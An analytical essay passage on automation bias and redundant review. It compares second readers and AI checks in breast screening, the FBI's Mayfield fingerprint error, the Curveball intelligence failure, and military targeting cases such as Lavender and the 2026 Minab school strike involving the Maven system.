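The most disputed recent case is Lavender, an Israeli military system. In April 2024, the magazines +972 and Local Call published an investigation based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. The officers said Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. They said reviewers often spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a strike, mainly to confirm that the target was a man, and that the military knew the system was wrong in about 10% of cases.

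The Israeli military denied using an AI system to identify militants or predict who is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources and said its rules require analysts to examine each target independently.

If the officers' account is right, the human check did little to improve accuracy. Suppose the system marks 100 people, of whom 90 are militants, all of them men, and ten are not militants, nine of them men. A reviewer who checks only for sex will reject one person and approve 99, of whom 90 are militants. Approval raises the chance that a target is correct from 90% to about 91%. By comparison, the fact-checkers in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment spent an average of 47 seconds on each statement, with 35 cents at stake.

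Twenty seconds could be enough for a final look at a file that other analysts had spent days on, so review time alone doesn't prove carelessness. The military describes an independent examination, which would imply earlier work of that kind. The two accounts could be tested against records of which evidence the reviewers opened and how many targets they rejected.

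## What changes when the second reader knows the first answer: radiology and fingerprints

Some of the best evidence on the value of a second opinion comes from breast screening. In many European programmes, two specialists read every mammogram. Some second readers can see the first reader's answer and others cannot, and biopsies and later diagnoses reveal many of their mistakes. Fingerprint examiners also check each other's work, but three experts who reviewed one of the field's most famous errors failed to catch it.

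### Two readers for every mammogram

In double reading, two readers each decide whether to recall the woman for further tests. Many programmes send disagreements to arbitration, where a third reader or a small group decides.

A second reader who doesn't know the first reader's answer finds cancers that the first one missed, but also raises false alarms. *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* covers 99,013 mammograms. The first readers recalled 2,928 women and found 616 cancers. The second readers recalled another 612 women, 82 of whom had cancer. The second reading found 13% more cancers and raised 530 more false alarms.

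*Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) compared blind and unblinded second readings for 1.1 million women in England. The screening software could show the word "Entered" in place of the first reader's decision, and did so for about a third of the women. When the first reader recalled a woman, the second reader agreed 61% of the time if blind and 67% if not. If the whole gap comes from seeing the earlier decision, the second reader was following the first in about one in twelve of the unblinded agreements to recall.

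This effect did not appear when the first reader had found nothing wrong. In those cases, second readers recalled about 2.3% of women at their first screening, whether or not they knew the first result. This is probably because nearly every scan is judged "normal", so the second reader learns very little from that result, whereas a recall suggests there is something to find. An analyst's judgement that a building is a headquarters is more like a recall.

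When the second reader copies a recall, the case skips arbitration, which might have cancelled the recall. After arbitration, 22.1% of recalled women had cancer if the second reading was blind, compared with 20.6% if it wasn't. Blinding had no clear effect on the number of cancers found. It may not have caused all of the improvement in recalls, because each centre mostly decided for itself whether to use it. Even the first readers, who had nobody to copy, recalled slightly fewer women in the blind group.

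In a Dutch study that Cooper and colleagues cite, blinding the second reader raised the share of cancers that screening caught from 76% to 83%, but also produced more false alarms. The Dutch programme recalled a woman whenever the readers disagreed, while the English one sent disagreements to arbitration. Blinding increased disagreement in England too, but there the main benefit seems to have been fewer false alarms. So the value of a blind reading depends on how the programme handles disagreement.

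*Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Staff and colleagues, 2023) examined 83,265 cases from Scotland, where second readers start without seeing the first reader's decision but can choose to look at it. Second readers agreed more often with colleagues more experienced than themselves and less often with less experienced ones. Deferring to a more experienced colleague can be sensible, and pairs who agreed more often did not find measurably fewer cancers. This is weak reassurance, because the 81 pairs found only about nine cancers each on average.

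### Computer-aided detection

In 1998, American regulators approved the first computer-aided detection (CAD) system, software that marks possible cancers on a mammogram. Radiologists were supposed to read the scan before looking at the marks, and not to drop a suspicion just because the software hadn't marked it.

Alberdi and colleagues (2004) tested how readers performed when the software failed. They gave 20 readers 60 cases with CAD output, half of them with cancer, and deliberately included many cancers that the software had handled wrongly. Another 19 readers judged the same cases without CAD. The readers with CAD caught fewer cancers, and the gap was widest for cancers the software had failed to mark. A missing mark apparently reassured them, much as a missing alert reassured the students in the flight simulator. But because the test included so many software failures, it couldn't show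 whether CAD did more harm than good in ordinary use.

Computer-aided detection (CAD) gave disappointing results in ordinary use. Fenton and colleagues (2007) studied 43 American screening facilities, seven of which adopted CAD. At those seven, the share of healthy women whom radiologists correctly cleared fell from 90.2% to 87.2%, and biopsies rose by about a fifth, but the number of cancers found did not rise significantly. Lehman and colleagues (2015) studied more than 600,000 digital mammograms from later years. Radiologists caught 85.3% of cancers with CAD and 87.3% without it, and they cleared about the same share of healthy women either way.

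Neither study was randomised, so the radiologists who used CAD may have differed from those who didn't. But Lehman and colleagues found that radiologists who read scans both with and without CAD caught fewer cancers with it. Perhaps frequent false alarms led them to dismiss the marks, while an unmarked scan still reassured them.

### Wrong suggestions and experienced readers

A newer experiment, by Dratsch and colleagues (2023), tested how radiologists respond when an AI suggests a wrong answer. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion*, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a scan looks. They saw suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

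The last column of the table applies the earlier arithmetic to those 40 mammograms, treating the radiologist as a check on the AI. It assumes the worst case, in which every wrong rating repeated the AI's wrong suggestion.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong | Minimum chance that an approved suggestion was right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 70% |
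| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 72% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 78% |

The AI was right 70% of the time before anyone reviewed it. In the worst case, a suggestion approved by an inexperienced radiologist was still only 70% likely to be right, and one approved by a very experienced radiologist was 78% likely to be right. The true figures may be somewhat better, since some of the wrong ratings may have differed from the AI's suggestion.

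The drop from about 80% to 20% compares right suggestions with wrong ones, so it reflects both the help radiologists got from the right ones and the harm from the wrong ones. Wrong suggestions were also more common than they would be with a good commercial system.

Experience also helped in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, a small study of nine readers looking for aneurysms (bulging blood vessels) in the brain. When the AI reported an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers rated the scan unremarkable in only 7 of 30 readings, compared with 19 of 30 without the AI. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both with and without it.

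### Confidence after the AI agrees

Most of this research records only whether doctors change their answers. Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024), in *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, also recorded confidence. They asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. After a two-week break, the experts repeated the task with an AI's estimate on the screen. When the AI's estimate was consistent with their first one, the experts were more confident and their second estimate was closer to the AI's.

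Rosbach and colleagues interpret this as confirmation bias, but the closeness is weak evidence for it. If an expert would give the same estimate twice anyway, and the AI's estimate happens to match the first one, the second will also match the AI's, even if the expert ignores the AI. The rise in confidence is stronger evidence, although nobody repeated the task without AI, so familiarity with the task may account for some of it. Time pressure made the experts rely more on the AI but, to the researchers' surprise, seemed to weaken the link between their final answer and the AI's agreement with their first one.

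Rosbach and colleagues also describe an experiment by Rosenbacke, in which doctors used an AI to assess the risk of recurring ear infections. When the AI confirmed a wrong diagnosis, almost no doctor changed it, and these cases made up two thirds of all the errors. The doctors weren't necessarily careless, since they had no obvious reason to change an answer that the AI supported. But a mistake is likely to survive a check when the doctor and the AI both make it.

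AI can change readers' confidence more often than their answers. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (Cîrlig, Olaru and colleagues, 2026), ten trainee radiologists read mammograms alone, then read them again four weeks later with access to an AI's output and their own earlier answers. The trainees changed their classification in 9.7% of 2,230 readings. In another 14.6%, they changed only their confidence. Across all readings, confidence rose more often than it fell.

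Some of that increase may have been justified. The trainees' classifications also moved closer to those of two experts, and the trainees flagged 82% of the scans the experts found suspicious, up from 72%. Like the pathology study, this one had no second reading without AI for comparison.

A study of tooth decay, *Human-AI Collaboration in Proximal Early Caries Lesion Detection*, measured confidence in right and wrong answers separately. Without AI, dental students, general dentists and dental radiologists were all more confident when they were right. With AI, confidence rose for both right and wrong answers, and the gap between the two narrowed for the students and general dentists, making their confidence a poorer guide to whether they were right. The radiologists' confidence still differed more clearly between right and wrong answers. If analysts respond like the students, a commander who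 asks "how sure are you?" will get a less useful answer after the AI check than before it.

### Screening trials in which AI helped

The best evidence in favour of AI checks comes from Sweden's MASAI trial, which randomly assigned about 106,000 women to AI-supported screening or ordinary double reading. The AI gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* reports that one radiologist read scans scored 1 to 9 and two read those scored 10. The AI also helped radiologists spot suspicious areas.

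AI-supported screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in the other group, and reduced the radiologists' reading workload by 44%, according to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*. Finding more cancers is not always a benefit, because some would never have caused harm. The trial's main outcome was therefore the number of interval cancers. Doctors diagnose these after a screening that found nothing, either before the next screening is due or within two years of a woman's last screening.

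*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. That 12% difference could easily be chance, but the result met the trial's standard for showing that AI-supported screening was no worse. AI-supported screening caught 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for ordinary double reading, and both cleared 98.5% of healthy women. This is strong evidence that a well-designed combination of people and AI can make fewer mistakes than two people.

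The German PRAIM study tested an AI that intervened mainly when it disagreed with the radiologist. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on 461,818 women, whose radiologists could choose for each scan whether to use the AI software. If a radiologist called a scan normal but the AI rated it highly suspicious, a "safety net" alert marked the suspicious area. The radiologist then had to reconsider and accept or reject the alert.

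In the AI group of 260,739 women, radiologists saw 2,233 alerts and accepted 1,077, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. So at least one alert in eleven flagged a cancer in a scan that the radiologist had just called normal, and some of the rejected alerts may also have been right. After statistical adjustment, radiologists detected 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.7 in the other group, with similar recall rates.

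PRAIM wasn't randomised, and some of the researchers work for Vara, the company that makes the software. Radiologists also tended to use the AI viewer for easy scans and switch to other software for difficult ones. Eisemann and colleagues changed their analysis to correct for this, and the result held up in several further checks.

The same software also used agreement in a riskier way. It tagged more than half of all scans "normal", and radiologists could see the tag before they read the scan. They spent a median of 16 seconds on tagged scans, compared with 30 on scans with neither a tag nor an alert. Radiologists in the AI group found 20 cancers among 154,891 tagged scans, while those in the other group found 25 among 107,164 scans that the AI had also rated normal. At the other group's rate, the AI group would have found about 36.

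So the tag may have led radiologists to miss about 16 cancers, far fewer than the 204 diagnosed after an alert. The estimate of 16 is very uncertain because the counts are small and radiologists chose which scans to read with the AI. The tag also saved time that radiologists could spend on harder scans, so it shouldn't be judged by missed cancers alone.

### Why the results differ

Part of the difference may come from when the reader learns the AI's answer. The radiologists in Dratsch and colleagues' study could see the AI's suggestion while they were still forming a view. A radiologist in PRAIM had already called the scan normal before the safety net appeared, so the AI's answer couldn't shape the first reading. If the radiologist and the AI both missed a cancer, no message appeared confirming the normal reading, although a radiologist who has come to expect alerts may still find their absence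 reassuring.

Reading order can't be the whole explanation, because radiologists were supposed to read first with CAD too. But CAD marked so many scans that a mark meant very little. PRAIM's radiologists saw an alert on fewer than 1% of scans, and the alerts were right often enough to be worth a careful look. The median reading time for scans that triggered the safety net was 99 seconds.

The AI's role also matters. In MASAI, scans with a high AI score got a second human reader, which directed people's attention to the cases where they were most likely to find something. In ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish study, the AI acted as an independent third reader. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, the radiologists couldn't see its results, and any scan above a set risk score went to a group discussion even if both radiologists had passed it. This did better than ordinary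 double reading. In all these designs, people do more work on a case when the AI flags it, whereas a commander who approves a strike because an AI agrees is using the AI to end the review.

If an AI is good enough, screening can improve even when radiologists accept all its mistakes, so the favourable trials don't show that radiologists resisted them. The trials measured cancers and recalls, not confidence, so doctors could also have become too sure of the answers on which they and the AI agreed without the results showing it.

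### The Madrid fingerprint

On March 11, 2004, bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed almost 200 people. Spanish police found a fingerprint on a bag of detonators and sent an image of it to the FBI. On March 19, the FBI identified it as that of Brandon Mayfield, an Oregon lawyer who had nothing to do with the attack. The FBI arrested him on May 6 and held him for two weeks. The case collapsed on May 19, when Spanish police matched the print to an Algerian man, Ouhnane Daoud. The Justice Department's Inspector General investigated the error in *A Review of the FBI's Handling of the Brandon Mayfield Case* (2006).

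An FBI examiner had found Mayfield through a computer search that returned 20 candidates. A retired examiner working on contract then verified the match, and the head of the unit reviewed it and agreed. Both knew the first examiner's conclusion. A court-appointed expert later agreed as well.

The review's chapter on causes, *Office of the Inspector General's Assessment of the Causes*, reports that disagreement in the laboratory was extremely rare. The unit chief had not had to settle a single dispute between an examiner and a verifier since taking the job in 2001, although the unit had made thousands of identifications. As the earlier arithmetic shows, a verifier's agreement can't justify much extra confidence when verifiers almost never disagree. Either the examiners were nearly always right and verification had little to add, or verification was failing to catch their mistakes.

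The unit chief admitted that respect for the two colleagues had biased the review. Even so, the Inspector General did not find enough evidence that the verification procedure caused the error, partly because the court's expert had no institutional loyalty to the FBI and still made the same mistake. That is a fair reason to doubt that workplace pressure caused the error, but a weaker reason to doubt that a blind reading would have helped. The expert later described a shift "toward agreement with the Bureau's identification", so that examination wasn't blind either.

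Mayfield's and Daoud's fingerprints were unusually alike, which might have fooled a blind examiner too. The first examiner marked 15 points of similarity between the print from the bag and Mayfield's finger. Ten of them corresponded to real features in roughly the same positions on Daoud's finger, but the other five didn't exist there. Investigators concluded that the examiners had looked at Mayfield's clear print and then interpreted blurred parts of the print from the bag to match it. An analyst who has read that a building is a headquarters could similarly interpret an indistinct shape on the roof as an antenna.

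The computer search made a close match more likely because it covered tens of millions of people and could find the innocent person whose print would most easily confuse an examiner. A fingerprint specialist told the investigators that 25 to 30 mistaken identifications had come up during 14 years on a certification board, and that all but one involved a computer search. When an AI system searches a whole population or city for possible targets, the civilians and buildings it wrongly selects will likewise tend to be the ones that look most like real targets, which are also the hardest for a second reader to reject.

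The FBI did get one dissenting opinion, on April 13, when Spanish police reported that Mayfield's print didn't match. The FBI stood by its identification and sent the unit chief to Madrid to explain it. By then its examiners had learned that Mayfield was a Muslim and had represented a convicted terrorist in a child custody case. The investigators concluded that this information probably contributed to the failure to reconsider. It also made the wrong match look more plausible, although it had no bearing on whose finger had touched the bag.

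### Blind verification after Mayfield

Before the error, FBI examiners could choose who verified their work and discuss it with them. If a verifier refused to confirm a match, a supervisor could ask someone else without recording the refusal, leaving a file that showed only agreement.

The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Progress in Responding to the Recommendations* (2011) reports that the FBI had changed much of this. Examiners had to record what they saw in the crime-scene print before looking at a suspect's print. If they noticed something new during the comparison, they marked it on a separate photograph to show which features they had found only afterwards. Supervisors chose the verifiers, who documented their own examinations on unmarked photographs.

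The FBI added blind verification for the cases it considered riskiest, mainly those that rested on a single print, but verifiers in other cases still knew the first examiner's conclusion. The blind verifier came from a different team and received a clean photograph instead of the computer's search results, which would have revealed that the system had suggested a match.

A blind verifier can still guess the first answer if examiners only ask for verification when they have found a match. An internal FBI review had proposed adding decoy prints that didn't match, but the laboratory found them difficult and slow to prepare. Instead, it sent blind verifiers some real cases that had ended in an exclusion or an inconclusive result. Examiners told the Inspector General that they couldn't guess the original conclusion.

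The FBI was less willing to change how it settled disputes. The Inspector General had wanted new examiners to take over a disputed case, because one of the original two might be "talked into" agreeing. The laboratory kept its rule that the original two should first try to resolve the matter between themselves. Disagreement had once been almost unheard of, but every examiner interviewed for the 2011 review had been involved in at least a few disputes.

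An FBI experiment gives some direct support for independent checking. When examiners declared a match, they were right 99.8% of the time, and a different examiner, judging the same prints independently, caught every false match. But there were few false matches to catch, so the experiment can't rule out a pair of prints that every examiner would wrongly match.

### What carries over to targeting

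The tendency to follow an earlier answer probably carries over to target review, where a trained person also interprets ambiguous evidence that somebody else has already labelled. It appeared in cancer screening and may have contributed to the Mayfield error, and readers followed both colleagues and computers. A second reader who knows the first label should therefore be less informative than one who doesn't, though we can't assume the effect is the same size for buildings as for English mammograms.

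The success of AI in screening is harder to transfer to military targeting, because radiologists can often find out whether a patient had cancer. A biopsy usually settles the question for a woman who is recalled, and many of the cancers that screening misses appear within a few years. This let the MASAI researchers compare the mistakes of the two groups. A military force that never learns what the buildings really were could run an AI check for years without knowing whether the check resembled PRAIM's safety net or CAD.

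A positive answer also has different consequences in screening and targeting. Fewer than one in five of the women recalled in PRAIM had cancer, which is acceptable because further tests clear the others. If two readers wrongly agree on a recall, a healthy woman has an anxious wait and perhaps a needle biopsy, but if an analyst and an AI wrongly agree on a target, the next step may be the attack itself. The PRAIM alert guarded against scans being wrongly read as normal. An equivalent alert in targeting would have to guard against the opposite error, which is identifying civilians or civilian objects as military.

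Armed groups also differ from tumours in that they disguise their positions and may learn what an AI system looks for. A checker's record from last year could therefore be a poor guide to its performance now, even in the same city.

Experience offered real protection in several of the medical studies, but it may not protect senior officers as well. Radiologists can learn from biopsies which of their suspicions were right. An analyst who rarely finds out what a building really was could do the job for just as long without becoming much better at recognising a wrong suggestion.

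## When every check relies on the same source: Iraq's weapons and the Minab school

A blind second reader can't copy the first reader's answer, but both will probably be wrong if the file they read is wrong. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American intelligence agencies reviewed and repeated a claim about biological weapons that came almost entirely from one man. In February 2026, American forces bombed a school in the Iranian city of Minab after several reviews had left it on record as a military site. In both cases the later reviews added very little because they drew on the same source as the earlier ones.

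### One engineer and almost a hundred reports

An Iraqi chemical engineer who had sought asylum in Germany told German intelligence officers that Iraq had built mobile factories for biological weapons. The Germans mostly kept American officers away from him but passed on his claims under the code name Curveball. Between January 2000 and September 2001, the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency distributed almost a hundred reports based on those claims.

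In a joint estimate in October 2002, American intelligence agencies stated with high confidence that Iraq had biological weapons. Inspectors found no stockpiles after the invasion. A presidential commission led by judge Laurence Silberman and former senator Charles Robb investigated the failure and concluded in its *Report to the President of the United States* (2005) that Curveball, who had supplied virtually all the intelligence on the mobile factories, was a fabricator. He admitted to the Guardian in 2011 that he had made the story up.

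Investigators can learn something by comparing a hundred reports from one informant, since a liar may contradict himself. But suppose an informant is 60% likely to be honest, and a liar in his position would produce just as many consistent, detailed reports. After a hundred reports he is still 60% likely to be honest, though someone who counted each report as a separate witness would be practically certain.

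The Silberman-Robb commission found that the short daily briefs for the President and other senior officials encouraged this mistake. Their headlines and constant repetition gave the impression of many reports confirming each other, when there were very few sources. Readers of the briefs were in much the same position as the study participants who read four articles quoting one economist, except that the briefs often didn't make clear that the reports shared a source.

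On February 5, 2003, Secretary of State Colin Powell told the United Nations Security Council that four human sources had described the mobile factories or laboratories. At least two of those sources were worthless. One was Curveball, and another was an Iraqi major whom the Defense Intelligence Agency had judged to be a fabricator in May 2002. The agency had sent out a notice about him but hadn't recalled his original report, and the people who prepared the estimate and Powell's speech kept using it.

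One independent check did contradict Curveball. Satellite images showed a wall across the path that trucks would have had to take at a site he had described. Analysts suggested that the wall might be a temporary structure, put up to deceive American intelligence. They had some reason to suspect this, because Iraq had hidden a real biological weapons programme from inspectors until 1995. But if analysts count a clear path as confirmation and a wall as deception, they can't use the images to test the claim.

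Iraq's record of concealment also gave analysts a fair reason to be suspicious before they had heard of Curveball, and the commission's findings don't imply that they should have thought Iraq harmless. But the analysts reported their suspicion as nearly certain.

### More information about the same horses

People can also become too confident by reading more of what is already in the file. In 1973, the psychologist Paul Slovic tested this with eight experienced handicappers, who predict the results of horse races. Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, made the experiment well known among analysts by describing it in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999).

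Slovic showed the handicappers 88 kinds of information from a typical record of a horse's past races, such as the weight it would carry. Each handicapper chose the items he considered most useful. They then predicted the results of 40 past races, with the names removed so that nobody could recognise the horses. They predicted each race four times, first with their five favourite items and then with 10, 20 and 40, and stated their confidence each time.

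On average, the extra information didn't make the handicappers more accurate. Two improved, three got worse and three stayed the same, but all eight grew steadily more confident. Their confidence roughly matched their accuracy when they had five items, but they were clearly overconfident by the time they had 40.

Eight handicappers is a small sample, and the design favoured this result because they had already used their best items in the first round. Many of the later items probably overlapped with the first five. So the experiment doesn't show that information is useless. Heuer concluded that once an expert has the minimum needed for an informed judgement, more detail of the same kind usually raises confidence but not accuracy.

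An AI system can produce that kind of detail in any quantity. From one old image and one old report, it could write a summary, a list of indicators, a comparison with similar buildings and a paragraph of reasoning. The commander would get a much longer file with no new facts about the building.

Heuer also warned analysts against being impressed by consistency, since reports may agree only because they repeat the same information. When everything in a file points the same way, an analyst should find out where each item came from before treating the agreement as confirmation.

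### What American analytic standards require

After the Iraq failure, Congress required the intelligence agencies to adopt common standards for analysis. The Director of National Intelligence issued them in 2007 as Intelligence Community Directive 203 and revised them in 2015. The standards require analysts to describe the quality and credibility of their sources, separate evidence from their own assumptions, and consider alternative explanations. A companion directive, number 206, covers citations and summaries of the sources' overall strength.

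Directive 203 also separates likelihood from confidence. Likelihood is the chance that something is true. The directive defines "likely" as 55% to 80% and "very likely" as 80% to 95%. Confidence is how solid the basis for that judgement is. Analysts mustn't put both in the same sentence, because readers confuse them.

The distinction would be useful in a target file. Suppose analysts think each of two buildings is 80% likely to be a headquarters. They have recent imagery, intercepted calls and an informant for the first building, but only a report from several years ago for the second. A new photograph could completely change their minds about the second building, but probably not about the first. A commander who sees only "80%" can't tell which building needs another look.

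The rule on sources can also be applied to an AI check. If a model rereads the old report on the second building and agrees with it, an accurate summary of the sources would still list one report, several years old. The model may have read that report more carefully than anyone else, but it has added no new evidence about the building.

An analyst who follows these standards can still honestly list five reports without knowing that they all came from one person, since agencies conceal informants' identities even from most of their own staff. The directives also concern written analysis, and it isn't clear how far they apply to a building's label in a target database. A planner who looks up that label may not see what evidence it was based on.

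### How a school stayed on record as a military site

The Shajareh Tayyebeh school for girls stood on land that once belonged to a base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Walls and separate entrances seem to have cut it off from the base by 2017, according to Torpey (2026), in *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike*. A satellite image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a soccer pitch and playground markings. The school had its own website and appeared on Google Maps. A Reuters investigation, carried in The Business Standard's *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence*, also reported that the school was easy to find.

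American databases still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. Tomahawk missiles hit the school at around 10:45 a.m. on February 28, 2026, the first day of the war. The strike killed 156 civilians, including 120 children, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). Other reports give totals as high as about 180.

At least one American analyst had noticed the change by 2019 and recorded remarks about the site in a digital intelligence tool, but that tool was not linked to the official database that the military uses to develop targets. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises an account in the Los Angeles Times, adds that staff reviewed the building several times afterwards without updating the database. As with the notice about the Iraqi major, the correction never reached the people who relied on the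 original information.

The database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, pointed out long-standing deficiencies in 2020. At least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to it. In the mid-2010s, some target data on Syria was 10 or 20 years old. Staff shortages probably made this worse. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who led Project Maven, the Pentagon's effort to apply AI to intelligence, called targeting a "moribund" career field and recalled that by 2017 he could barely find people to do it.

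Officers at Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, created the coordinates for the strike from outdated data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency, according to the preliminary findings described in Oman Observer's *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says* (2026).

### What the reviews could have found

A review adds information only if the reviewer would have answered differently had the building been something else. Suppose a database lists 100 sites as military, but five have since become schools, clinics or offices. A reviewer who only confirms that each target's name and coordinates match the database will approve all 100. Five such reviewers will also approve all 100, so a site that passes all five reviews is still 95% likely to be military.

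Suppose one reviewer instead compares each site with a recent photograph, catches four of the five changes and doesn't reject any real military sites. Of the 96 sites that remain, 95 are military, or about 99%. Checking the sites against the database would catch none of the five changes, no matter how many times it was done.

Repeated reviews can make an old record look more reliable. If staff enter a new date each time they review a file, the file may have a recent date even though its newest evidence is many years old. Nobody has reported that this happened at Minab, but a planner would have reason to trust a file that colleagues had reviewed several times. The planner could discount those reviews only by knowing what each colleague had looked at.

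Old imagery, which reports of the investigation also blame, is an imperfect explanation. The Decoder, citing the New York Times, says the imagery was seven years old. That would date it to about 2019, after the walls had gone up and after the image that shows a soccer pitch and playground markings. If the figure is right and the picture was sharp enough, it already showed signs of a school. Its age would then matter less than the failure to compare it with an earlier image, or to recognise a school where people expected a military site. Semafor describes the changes as subtle and says reviewers who hadn't compared newer and older images would have had little reason for doubt.

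Two reviews might have brought in people who hadn't already assessed the site. One was vetting by the wider intelligence community, which was optional. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it before the first day of a new campaign would be unthinkable, but it's unclear whether anyone requested it for this site. The other was a review by specialists in preventing civilian harm. Torpey reports that Central Command's team for this work had shrunk from ten people to one, and that nobody from such a team reviewed the Minab site before the strike.

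We can't tell from a single strike how often the whole process fails. American and Israeli forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and we would expect about one mistake even from a process that was right 99.9% of the time. Minab is more worrying because the ordinary reviews didn't catch the mistake, even though the evidence against the label had been public for years and an analyst had written some of it down. Wrong entries that are harder to spot could easily have survived the same reviews.

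### What investigators have and haven't published

The Pentagon had not released its findings by November 26, 2026, O'Connor reports. According to Egypt Independent, lawmakers say that a general from outside Central Command submitted a first version of the report in April and that Central Command has held it since. In May, Central Command's head, Admiral Brad Cooper, told Congress that the Pentagon was "coming to an end" of its investigation, according to Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026). In September, a United Nations fact-finding mission reported reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime by failing to verify the target and acting recklessly. The Defense Department declined to comment.

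Most of what the public knows therefore comes from officials who spoke to journalists anonymously, and there are fewer sources than the number of articles suggests. Torpey's article in Gizmodo and those in the New Indian Express and The Yeshiva World all rely on Bloomberg's reporting for the September account of the investigation. The story of the 2019 analyst probably also comes from one piece of reporting. The Decoder credits it to the Los Angeles Times and Torpey credits a June Bloomberg report, but The Decoder's summary also mentions a government spokesperson's reply to Bloomberg. A reader who found the same details in five places might feel much surer of them than the evidence justifies.

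The details may still be right. Bloomberg's reporters spoke to several officials involved in the review, and anyone can compare the description of the site with commercial satellite images. The claims about what Central Command users expected from their software are much harder to check from outside.

### Two accounts of Maven's part

The Maven Smart System, built by Palantir, combines satellite images, radar and other intelligence in one program that staff can also use to plan strikes. It can suggest targets, rank them and match them with weapons. People disagree about what it contributed to the mistake at Minab.

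In March, Semafor's sources, who included former military officials and people familiar with parts of the bombing campaign, blamed humans rather than AI. They described the Minab compound as a fixed target that would have come from a list Central Command had compiled over decades. The military was mostly using AI to find unknown or moving targets. On this account, people failed to notice the changes in the imagery or to add public information about the school to the database, and AI would have been unlikely to make the same mistake. A simple internet search might have prevented the strike.

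Semafor also reported that the military already had an AI check, computer-vision software that could compare satellite images pixel by pixel to find changes. By common practice, staff used it only if a human reviewer had flagged something odd. It isn't clear whether anyone did so for Minab. This practice was poorly suited to catching a mistake like this one, because reviewers who had no doubts had no reason to request a check that might have raised them.

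But in September, officials involved in the Pentagon's review told Bloomberg that over-reliance on Maven was one of three failures, along with bad intelligence and outdated imagery. Staff had entered the Minab site into Maven with other candidates, and the site came out as a recommended target for the first day. Work on target lists, which had once taken hours, took minutes. Some users, according to these officials, thought Maven would warn them if a record was out of date or if pieces of intelligence conflicted, although it's unclear why they expected this.

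If the officials are right, that expectation meant users were counting on a check that didn't exist. They would have seen no warning about Minab and taken this as a sign that the record was sound. But they would have seen no warning whatever the building was, so the likelihood ratio was 1. This is worse than having no check if it made anyone look less carefully, as the missing alerts did with the students in the flight simulator.

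According to Torpey, a Palantir spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company "is not responsible for the underlying data" or for finding flaws in the intelligence, and that nothing shows its software was at fault. Two people familiar with the company's contracts agreed that the government is primarily responsible for the quality of the data.

Most of this can be true at once. People created the wrong entry and failed to correct it. The software may have worked as its makers intended, while some users relied on it for something it wasn't designed to do. If so, the company was relying on the military to ensure the quality of the data, while some military staff were relying on the software to do it. This would be the same problem as in Sagan's example of guards who each expect someone else to catch the intruder.

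The accounts differ on whether the strike would have happened without Maven. Stale target data was a problem in Syria before the military had the system, so this kind of mistake doesn't require AI. But the officials who spoke to Bloomberg said the pace of the opening attack reduced the time for further confirmation, and it's hard to imagine that pace without software like Maven. I find the September account more informative because those officials had worked on the review itself, but it's weaker on motives, because people who approved a terrible mistake may remember having expected a warning, just as the pilots in the engine-fire experiment remembered signs of fire that were never there.

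Some critics think it is too narrow to ask only whether AI made the mistake. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that AI didn't necessarily create the faulty intelligence, but that such systems can amplify existing failures and make them routine. Larry Lewis, who has advised the Defense Department on civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian casualties in his experience "often came from false assumptions that go unchallenged". Lewis said AI can speed up that type of error if it only copies what the military already does.

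### What the new checks look at

After the strike, Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to the Maven system, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag anomalies and inconsistencies, and help analysts work out whether a building has a military or civilian use. The military has also added more open-source (publicly available) intelligence and strengthened its procedures for refreshing planned targets before a strike.

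Some of these changes add new evidence about a building, and others mainly reanalyse information the military already has. The last column of the table is a judgement based on the reported facts about Minab, because nobody has published a test of the new features.

| Change | What it draws on | Would it have caught the mistake at Minab? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flagging inconsistencies | Mostly existing intelligence | Only if something within its reach conflicted with the label; the 2019 remarks were in a separate system |
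| Reassessing the underlying intelligence | Existing reports and images, including their dates | Possibly, if the old image was clear enough or its age triggered a warning |
| Adding open-source data | New evidence | Probably, because the school had a website and appeared on Google Maps |
| Refreshing planned targets | New evidence if staff obtain a recent image, otherwise the old record | Probably with a recent image, probably not without one |

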